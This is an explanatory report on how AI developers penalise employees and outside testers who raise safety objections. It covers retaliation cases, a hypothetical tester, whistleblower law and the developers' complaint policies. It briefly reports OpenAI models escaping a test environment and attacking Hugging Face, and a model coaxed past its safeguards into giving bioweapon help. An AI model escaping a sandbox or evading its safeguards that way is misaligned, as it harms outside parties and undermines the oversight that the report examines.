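# Protecting good-faith safety objections from penalties in disputes with AI developers

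## What is a safety objection, and why would anyone be penalised for it?

A safety objection is a claim that an AI developer's model, test or decision is unsafe, or that it breaks the developer's own safety commitments. The developers in this report are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train large general-purpose models and largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to use or sell. The objector is the person or organisation that makes the claim.

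The objection then enters a dispute process, which may be as informal as a talk with a manager or as formal as a court case. During this process, the objector may suffer a penalty, which is any loss that someone imposes because of the objection, such as dismissal, forfeited shares, a lawsuit, a cancelled contract or a closed account. Lawyers call the penalty retaliation when the law protects the objection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing. A warning that a model is dangerous may describe none of those things, so these safeguards may not cover it.

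Developers have a commercial motive to resist safety objections, because objections slow them down. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to New York Times reporting in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

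A company can also have defensible reasons to discipline someone who happens to have objected, such as leaking trade secrets or doing the job badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a rival could obtain a company's secrets by hiring away one employee, and a public description of a dangerous capability could help the wrong people copy it. So the two sides of a dispute often agree that the objector lost something but disagree about why.

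### Who objects, and to what

Safety staff are the obvious objectors, since finding faults is their job. Other employees object too. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer complained that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, was producing violent content alongside images of children. Contractors do similar work without the status of employees. Outside assessors, who examine a developer's models or practices independently or for another organisation, can also object. Some are auditors hired to review a developer's safety claims, as the nonprofit evaluator METR was by Anthropic. Others are invited testers, including "red-teamers", who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model before criminals do. Their objections may concern the examination itself. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Apollo Research, a testing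 organisation invited by OpenAI, had complained that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation.

A safety objection may be about a skipped test. Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* reports that Devin Kim alleges in a 2026 lawsuit that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba misdescribed a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that European Union rules required. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* adds that xAI and its parent SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

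A misreported result is harder for outsiders to spot, because there is a credible-looking number. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the company's published scores for its Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. Those were capability scores, so the immediate harm was to customers and competitors, but doing the same with a safety test would hide a danger.

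Objectors also complain about releases that go against the developer's own safety framework, the document setting out how it will assess and limit risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would place each new model in a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. By mid-September it had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for either in any category. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California law at least three times. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" of its compliance and that it had assessed the models under a separate, older framework. Anyone could check this objection against published documents, unlike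 Kim's and LeCun's, which depended on inside knowledge.

### The course of a dispute

Suppose an engineer named Mara tests models at a frontier developer, a company that trains models above the computing threshold in recent laws, usually 10^26 operations. In its framework, the company has promised to test "each model" for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Mara's team ran the test in March. The engineers then trained the model for another six weeks, and nobody repeated the test. Release is nine days away. Mara thinks the March result no longer holds. The head of evaluations thinks the extra training covered only computer code and cannot have changed the result. Both are competent, and the framework does not specify which version of a model the company must test.

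Mara first takes her objection to her manager. The manager can already penalise her at this point, usually in small ways that she would struggle to prove, such as leaving her out of release meetings or marking her down for poor judgement in her next review. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey in which one AI employee expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

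The release date stands, so Mara writes to the company's internal line for reporting concerns and attaches the March test logs. Such lines vary. Under a process that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, any employee can flag a suspected incident of model misbehaviour, and the safety and alignment teams sort the cases. The company is to disclose the simplest within six business days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The people Mara has criticised may now learn her name, and the logs may prompt a separate inquiry into how she handled confidential files. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers call that reason a pretext in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

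The reviewers side with the head of evaluations. Rejecting Mara's objection is not in itself a penalty, and they may well be right. But she is now disputing a decision, so a manager can describe the same persistence as insubordination. If she refuses to sign the release checklist, the company can discipline her for the refusal without mentioning her objection. Airline workers have a defence against this because, as Wilson and colleagues note, they may refuse work that they reasonably believe would violate aviation rules.

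Mara can still take her concern past the reviewers to the board, or outside the company to a regulator. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) reports that the Microsoft engineer did both, going to the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission. She could also go to the press, which would carry the most legal risk. If she goes outside the company, she has to consider the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity for disclosing trade secrets only if she does so in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She suspects a danger but is unsure about the law, so the threat of a lawsuit can deter her before she has sent anything. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz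 and Koch, 2026) argues from a federal audit report that such agreements deter people even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

Suppose she writes to the regulator anyway, and three weeks after the release the company dismisses her, citing a reorganisation. Her salary may be the smaller loss, because staff at leading developers receive much of their pay in shares that they can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. The company can therefore hurt a former employee financially long after she leaves. An engineer on a work visa may also lose the right to stay in the country.

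Mara contests the dismissal before a labour agency, in court or, if her contract requires it, in private arbitration. The company will say that her job had become redundant. Under the contributing-factor rule, which many modern whistleblower laws use, she only has to show that her objection played some part in the dismissal, and the company must then justify its decision. She will probably also have to show that the objection was honest, reasonable or both, without access to the servers that hold the test logs. The dispute can harm her further through legal fees, a counterclaim over the files, or employers who would rather not hire a litigant. It can also take years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that handles many retaliation complaints, took nearly four years to investigate the case of the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett.

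If Mara had been an outside assessor, the dispute would have been shorter. A developer can suspend an outside tester's account under its terms of service after the first awkward message, and the tester has no job with the developer that a court could restore. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who are well placed to see a developer report its results selectively or misrepresent them to a regulator. But these evaluators are contracted to their own organisations, which often work with the developer under unpaid partnerships, so a law that protects the developer's employees and contractors may not cover them. Their employers may also prefer that they keep quiet so that the developer will invite the organisation back.

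### Why AI differs from accounting fraud

An accountant who finds fake revenue knows someone has broken a law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, forbids retaliation against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of securities rules. The Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, protects people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and can reward them with money.

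No law yet covers many of the harms that people fear from AI. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that this leaves a gap in the usual whistleblower laws, which protect people who report lawbreaking. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI, a company's internal tests find that a model, after a little coaxing past its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells the government. The most important whistleblower statute for the industry is California's general one, because most leading developers have their headquarters there. It would protect that employee only if the release broke some law or regulation.

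In July 2024, OpenAI employees tried to get around this by filing a complaint with the SEC. Part of their argument, as Wilson and colleagues describe it, was that a company misleads its investors when it fails to keep its public safety commitments. But under this argument, staff at a company that had made no such commitments would have nothing to report, even if it built something equally dangerous.

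California has since closed part of the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Releasing a model in violation of its developer's framework, previously only a broken promise, is now illegal and carries a fine of up to $1 million. But developers write their own frameworks, and Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". While the state's policy report was still in draft, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had warned that protecting only those who report breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 is not that narrow, since it also protects some warnings of catastrophic risk where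 no rule has been broken. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the OnLabor blog, adds that the law does not protect contractors, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address such risks.

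Secrecy makes matters worse. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that the public had access to none of the models in the Hugging Face attack, which included one OpenAI had not released and versions of another without its usual guardrails. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

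Outside reviewers work on terms set by the developer that gives them access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing and, METR says, changed none of METR's conclusions, but readers had to take the arrangement on trust. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, does not let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. It also stops Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

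In an AI dispute, the developer commonly runs the test, keeps the results, decides whether they are good enough, and employs or gives access to the person who says they are not. The difference from accounting fraud is one of degree, since a fraudulent company also keeps its own books and employs its own accountants. But accounting has settled standards, and listed companies must submit to outside audit.

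In the United States, federal law generally does not protect private-sector employees from dismissal for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Most state whistleblower laws do not either, because they cover only reports of lawbreaking. Exceptions include federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways, broader laws in New York and Illinois, and SB 53, which protects some staff in California. Courts have also made rules against dismissals that offend public policy, but employees can seldom predict what those rules cover.

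Anyone who wants to protect people like Mara therefore has to find out how developers actually penalise objectors, since a law against dismissal does little to protect an objector's shares or access. They also have to decide whether to protect objections that are correct, objections that are honest, or objections that a reasonable person with the same information could have made. The hardest question is who can judge whether an objection qualifies when the facts are technical and experts disagree about them, such as what six more weeks of training did.

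## How have objectors been penalised so far?

Most of what outsiders know about these penalties comes from people who left OpenAI. A former Facebook executive's dispute with Meta is also well documented. It is not about AI, but it shows how a company can use a contract to silence a critic. The companies contest almost every case.

### Dismissal

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason or none, unless a law or contract prohibits that reason.

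Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. He wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithms or its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. He says in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* that the few colleagues and leaders who read it mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later the company had a serious security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Human resources then gave him a formal warning.

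OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking. He says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had cleared of sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment, as staff often did at the time. He says OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, although the company had already published a similar timeline. He also says the company told him it would have given him only another warning if not for the security memo. An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*).

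Aschenbrenner is the only named source for what OpenAI told him about the memo, and the company may have had other motives. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the dismissal at the time, described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign a letter calling for Altman's return, and he says a company lawyer asked about his loyalty before the dismissal. Former colleagues also told Goldman that he could be abrasive. An executive who disliked the memo, the document, the internal politics and his manner might not know which of them decided the dismissal.

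In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed the "adult mode" that Altman announced the previous October, which would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by TechSpot, the dismissal followed a male colleague's accusation of sex discrimination. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised.

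Two months later OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from staff, investors and advisors. People with quite different interests came to share her objection, which suggests that it was reasonable. But this is little evidence of why she lost her job, because someone can be right about a product and still have treated a colleague unfairly. Establishing the reason would require knowing what the colleague reported and how OpenAI checked it, and companies rarely disclose such personnel matters.

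Like Aschenbrenner, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 dispute a charge of mishandling information. The charge may recur because confidentiality rules at these companies are so broad that almost anyone who discusses safety with outsiders has broken one, which would let managers bring the charge whenever they want. Or objectors may really break the rules more often than their colleagues do, because they have a reason to circulate documents. Devin Kim is suing xAI, which he says fired him for raising safety concerns. His allegations are so far unproven, but the lawsuit could reveal more than the OpenAI disputes have, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages.

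### Why the cause is hard to prove

Mara, the imaginary tester, lost her job three weeks after the release, in what her company called a reorganisation. To show that her objection played a part, she would want to know when managers first put her post on the list of cuts, whether they also cut the posts of testers who had not objected, and what they wrote to one another between her objection and her dismissal. The company holds all of this information. A genuine reorganisation could also have given a resentful manager the chance to choose her.

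The contributing-factor rule helps with mixed motives. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the memo played a part in his dismissal even if he had also leaked something, so he could satisfy the rule if the law protected the memo. But an objector still needs evidence, and often has only the timing. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy a California law that presumes retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report. The employer must then rebut that presumption, but an employer who knows the rule can avoid it by waiting until the 90 days have passed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister within weeks of her objection, so she would have met the time limit. Aschenbrenner probably would not have, because several months passed between his warning and his dismissal.

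### Equity and the promise not to criticise

Employees usually earn their shares, or similar units, over several years. Those already earned are "vested", and someone who leaves early normally forfeits the rest. Dismissal can therefore be expensive for an employee even when the company takes nothing back. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, according to self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues.

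Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take away equity that departing staff had already earned. Its exit papers included a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company. A former employee bound only by a confidentiality clause, which covers the company's private information, could probably still tell a newspaper that the company releases models too quickly, provided they relied on public facts. A non-disparagement clause would prohibit that criticism even if it was correct. According to the Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's clause lasted for life, and merely acknowledging that it existed was a violation.

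Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused to sign. He had come to think that the company's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. For example, he told the New York Times, in a report the NZ Herald carried, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4, but Microsoft says the Indian tests used no OpenAI model. In 2023 Kokotajlo urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and he says Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024. He was prepared to lose his vested equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned.

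Vox revealed the exit terms the following month. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI wrote to former employees within days to confirm that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing clauses, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. The release covered a majority of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

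Kokotajlo did not lose his shares, and nobody can show that OpenAI would have taken them. But departing employees had to decide whether to sign without knowing whether they would lose theirs. It is unclear how much Altman knew. He apologised for the provision and said he had been unaware of it. Vox then published leaked company documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that used equity as leverage over former employees, as Gizmodo recounts. Altman approved the papers by signing them, but he may not have read the provision.

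The episode may not be typical of the industry. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual" in comments to Vox that Business Insider repeated. If the threat was unusual, OpenAI's exit papers are weak evidence about how other developers treat people who leave.

Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of June 2024. They asked developers to make four commitments:

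- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

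The signatories accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it before going public.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo said they did so because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had promised less than two weeks earlier to leave vested equity alone, but that promise does not seem to have reassured them. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, signed by name, though one person is too few for a comparison between the companies. OpenAI responded that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

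Former employees have since criticised OpenAI openly. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the old exit terms, anyone who had signed would have risked their shares by joining such a brief.

### Arbitration at $50,000 a breach

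Arbitration is a private hearing that replaces a court case when a contract requires it. It usually affects employees by keeping them from suing their employer in court. But a company can also bring a case against a former employee, and if the contract sets fixed damages for each breach, that person can end up owing a large sum just for talking.

Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now part of Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. She had accused her superior Joel Kaplan, now Meta's policy chief, of sexual harassment. Meta told KQED that it fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that an investigation had found her allegations misleading and unfounded. When she left, she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. Meta says she signed voluntarily, but she says she was under duress and alleges that the company would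 otherwise not have reimbursed more than $300,000 in business expenses.

In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published a memoir, *Careless People*, which repeats the accusations against Kaplan and describes alleged efforts by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to win favour with Chinese officials. Meta went to arbitration, and the day after publication an emergency arbitrator barred her from promoting the book until the full arbitration decides otherwise, according to TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment*. The arbitrator heard only Meta's side. According to PPC Land, Wynn-Williams says Meta sent its notice to an email address she had not used in years.

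The arbitrator found that Meta would probably win its contract claim. He did not have to find that the book was false, because a non-disparagement clause forbids true criticism too. Meta calls the allegations "false and defamatory", but if it had sued for defamation in an American court, a central question would have been whether they were true.

Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach, along with other damages and any book proceeds it can trace to the breaches. The $50,000 is "liquidated damages", a sum fixed in advance, so Meta does not have to prove what any particular remark cost it. If the arbitrator counted each interview as one breach, twenty interviews would cost Wynn-Williams $1 million. Meta said in September 2025 that she had not yet had to pay anything, according to press reports quoted on Slashdot. In March 2026 it asked for a further sanction of $1,500 per violation.

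Wynn-Williams sued Meta in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Her lawyers want the court to set aside the emergency order as an unlawful prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens, and to declare both the non-disparagement and the arbitration clauses unenforceable. They also asked the court to suspend the order while the case runs (Selendy Gay, *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2026). The free-speech argument faces an obvious difficulty because the First Amendment restrains the government, and Meta can reply that a private arbitrator was enforcing a private contract.

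An AI developer could use the same clauses against a former tester who criticised its safety work. Some developers may still be able to. For example, when OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements in 2024, it left mutual agreements in force.

### Legal bills and visas

A dispute can ruin an objector financially before it is decided. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court* states that Meta's action drove Wynn-Williams close to bankruptcy. Blueprint is an ally of hers, a campaign group that had given her a whistleblowing prize, and it offers no figures. Still, its claim is compatible with Meta's statement that she had paid no damages, because legal fees and lost income can exhaust someone's savings without any award against them.

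Objectors can face legal bills before they raise an objection. An employee may have to pay a lawyer to explain what a confidentiality agreement permits, then pay again to bring a retaliation complaint, and again if the company sues to enforce the agreement. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, helped Kokotajlo's group for free, but few objectors can count on such help.

Many people at frontier developers hold visas such as the H-1B, which depend on the employer's continued sponsorship, so dismissal threatens their right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues point out that these employees risk uprooting their families and losing years of progress towards permanent residence. An ordinary dismissal can have these effects without any explicit threat from the employer. An employer could also keep the objector on but decline to renew the sponsorship, which might not look like a penalty.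 Gitau and colleagues name no AI employee to whom this has happened, though the risk is a plausible deterrent.

### The people who stay silent

Expecting a penalty can keep employees silent even if no one imposes it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined what encourages and discourages reports of wrongdoing in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (March 2026). Its auditors reviewed documents and interviewed officials from four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that assist whistleblowers or advise employers. Specialists from at least four of the six organisations said that unclear or overly restrictive confidentiality agreements can deter people from reporting. The specialists said this is true even of agreements that a court would not enforce.

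GAO chose the organisations for their experience rather than at random. It did not survey employees who had kept quiet or look at AI companies in particular. The finding that unenforceable agreements deter reports therefore rests on testimony from people who have seen many cases, and it does not measure how many reports are lost.

The evidence from AI workers has a similar limit. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a company working under a State Department commission, published a report after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose influence over future decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. A law against dismissal would do little to relieve that fear, which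 is different from the fear of losing a job or shares. But these were private conversations, not answers to a standard question, so they cannot show what share of employees feel this way. Neither can the single answer that Wilson and colleagues quote from an anonymous survey.

A handful of public cases cannot show how often developers penalise objectors. Working out a rate would require knowing how many objections employees raise, including those that managers accept or reject without penalising anyone. The people who go public are also unusual. Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his wealth, and Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund within months of his dismissal that later grew to more than $1.5 billion. Someone with a family, a visa and a signed non-disparagement agreement is much less likely to speak to a reporter, so there may be many more penalties than the public cases suggest.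 On the other hand, an employee dismissed for good reason has an incentive to blame an earlier safety objection, and journalists have little reason to write about managers who listen. The concentration of cases at OpenAI could mean that the company punishes more objectors than its rivals do or that reporters watch it more closely.

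## What do AI developers' own complaint procedures promise?

When Aschenbrenner sent his security memo to members of OpenAI's board, the company had not published a procedure for handling such warnings. It published one in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit papers. In that three-page policy, OpenAI (2024) told staff that they should feel free to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal". OpenAI's (2026) current *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, explains in 13 pages who may report, what happens to a report and which penalties the company forbids.

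Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, reviewed it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic keeps its general whistleblowing policy internal.

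Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published their complaint procedures. Outsiders must rely on general codes of conduct and the companies' answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute released one set of answers as *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and a newer set in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index does not grade Microsoft but names it among large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

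In the last three rows below, most entries rest on the companies' own survey answers, which outsiders cannot check against a policy.

| Developer | Public text | Subjects covered | Who may report | Who handles the report | Feedback and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Staff, contractors, others providing services | Compliance team with subject experts | Notice that the review has ended; no appeal mentioned |
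| Anthropic | Policy on framework breaches only | Suspected breaches of the framework | Employees, board members, apparently research partners | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer (December 2025 version) | No deadline or appeal found |
| Google DeepMind | Google's Code of Conduct | Breaches of law or policy, and other credible safety concerns | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Managers, HR, ethics office or helpline; board audit committee for top executives | Acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to escalate missed deadlines; some provision for appeal |
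| Meta | Code of Conduct | Breaches of law or policy, and other credible safety concerns | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | For AI risks, a protocol still in development | No deadline or appeal found |
| xAI | None | Breaches of law | Employees; wider cover unclear | Legal department, HR or a manager | No deadlines; no appeal found |

xAI's scope is much the narrowest. Devin Kim's allegation about tests that European rules required would fall within it, but a warning that a perfectly legal model is dangerous would not. Anthropic's public policy has a similar limit, since it applies only to breaches of the company's own framework. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for staff, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The anonymous channel, however, is specifically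 for framework breaches.

The policies differ in which non-employees they cover. Google applies its Code to temporary workers, vendors and independent contractors. OpenAI includes "anyone else providing services", which may cover a paid outside tester, but it names former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. Anthropic's policy seems to cover evaluation organisations too, although AIWI still wanted Anthropic to clarify the extent of that coverage.

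### Two tracks at OpenAI

OpenAI separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns" and promises more to people who report misconduct. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, including an intentional breach of an AI safety policy. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then picks a team with no conflict of interest to gather documents and interview the people involved. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. After some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may check 30 to 45 days later whether anyone has punished that person.

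Under OpenAI's policy, a safety concern can be any good-faith worry that the company's technology might harm customers, third parties or society, even if no rule has been broken. The policy therefore covers lawful dangers that most whistleblower statutes miss. But OpenAI states that its review of these concerns is not a formal investigation. The Compliance team, helped by subject experts, checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter as a business or policy decision, or pass it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee.

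If Mara's company had copied this policy, her complaint about the biological-weapons test would go down the second track unless she could show that somebody had broken the rule on purpose. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its safety framework as a safety concern. Compliance would probably find that the head of evaluations had the authority to decide, knew about the six extra weeks of training and had a reason to think they made no difference. It could then close the case without anyone repeating the test. Mara would be told that the review was over, but the policy sets its two-day and 30-day targets only for misconduct complaints. OpenAI also doesn't promise to hold back a release during a review.

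Limiting the review this way is sensible, because if Compliance reopened every technical argument, it would become a second safety team with less expertise than the first. OpenAI warns staff that people can disagree about safety in good faith and that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. Still, an employee can be right about the model and lose, because the reviewers examine how the company reached its decision.

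### How the wording can penalise an objector

"Good faith" often suggests pure motives as well as honesty. If a policy protects only good-faith reports and doesn't define the term, a manager can admit that a warning was reasonable and still punish the person who gave it by arguing that she wanted to embarrass a rival or save her own job.

OpenAI's definition mostly avoids this. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", regardless of motive. The standard is also fairly easy to meet, because Mara would only have to believe that the question of the March test deserved more attention, not that the model was dangerous. She would still be protected if the extra training turned out to be harmless.

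OpenAI withdraws protection from people who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading. That leaves a gap for someone who sincerely believes something no reasonable colleague would, because that person is neither lying nor holding a reasonable belief. The company first decides which beliefs are reasonable. Persistence is risky for a similar reason. Once Compliance has closed Mara's case, a manager could argue that her concern needs no further attention and that she loses protection if she raises it again.

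It is harder to tell which test the other developers use. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire asked whether each policy protects people who report in "good faith" or with "reasonable cause to believe", and every one of them that answered said yes. Either standard would justify a yes, so the answers do not show whether a company can examine motives. The institute still gave all five developers full marks on this point, including xAI, which has no public text to support its answer.

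Other phrases in OpenAI's policy give managers some discretion. Staff should raise concerns "thoughtfully, constructively, and in a timely way", and retaliation does not include "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some such exception, or one objection would make an employee immune from criticism. But managers can easily pass off a small penalty as feedback. OpenAI does forbid some subtle penalties, such as a pattern of isolating an objector. It also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct. Mara could rely on that protection if she refused to sign the release checklist, but only if the release was actually misconduct and not just what she considered a mistake.

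A rule that staff must use internal channels first can do more damage, because it lets a company discipline someone for sending an accurate letter to a regulator. OpenAI has no such rule. It lets staff go straight to a government body without telling the company, and promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. Google also tells staff that they can always report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. In late 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it protected outside reports only when they went to a competent regulator.

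OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct, so managers can cite the same policy that protects an objector against her if she takes such information to reporters or outside experts. On the page announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that revealing trade secrets remains prohibited except in legally protected disclosures. If Aschenbrenner sent his brainstorming document to three outside researchers today, the policy would not protect him if the document contained confidential information, and he and the company disagreed about whether it did.

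The companies' survey answers can sound more generous than this. The questionnaire asked about disclosures to outsiders ("e.g., regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups") when internal channels fail. OpenAI answered that such disclosures are "broadly protected" and noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure and gave Google 10, although Google had no public whistleblowing policy. An employee who went to a newspaper relying on a survey answer would be taking a serious risk.

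Even a well-worded promise may not bind the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim that right. American technology companies routinely use at-will clauses, which can act as such a disclaimer. If OpenAI broke its own rule against retaliation, the objector might therefore have a claim only where a statute separately protected her.

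### "Publish Your Policies" and the grades

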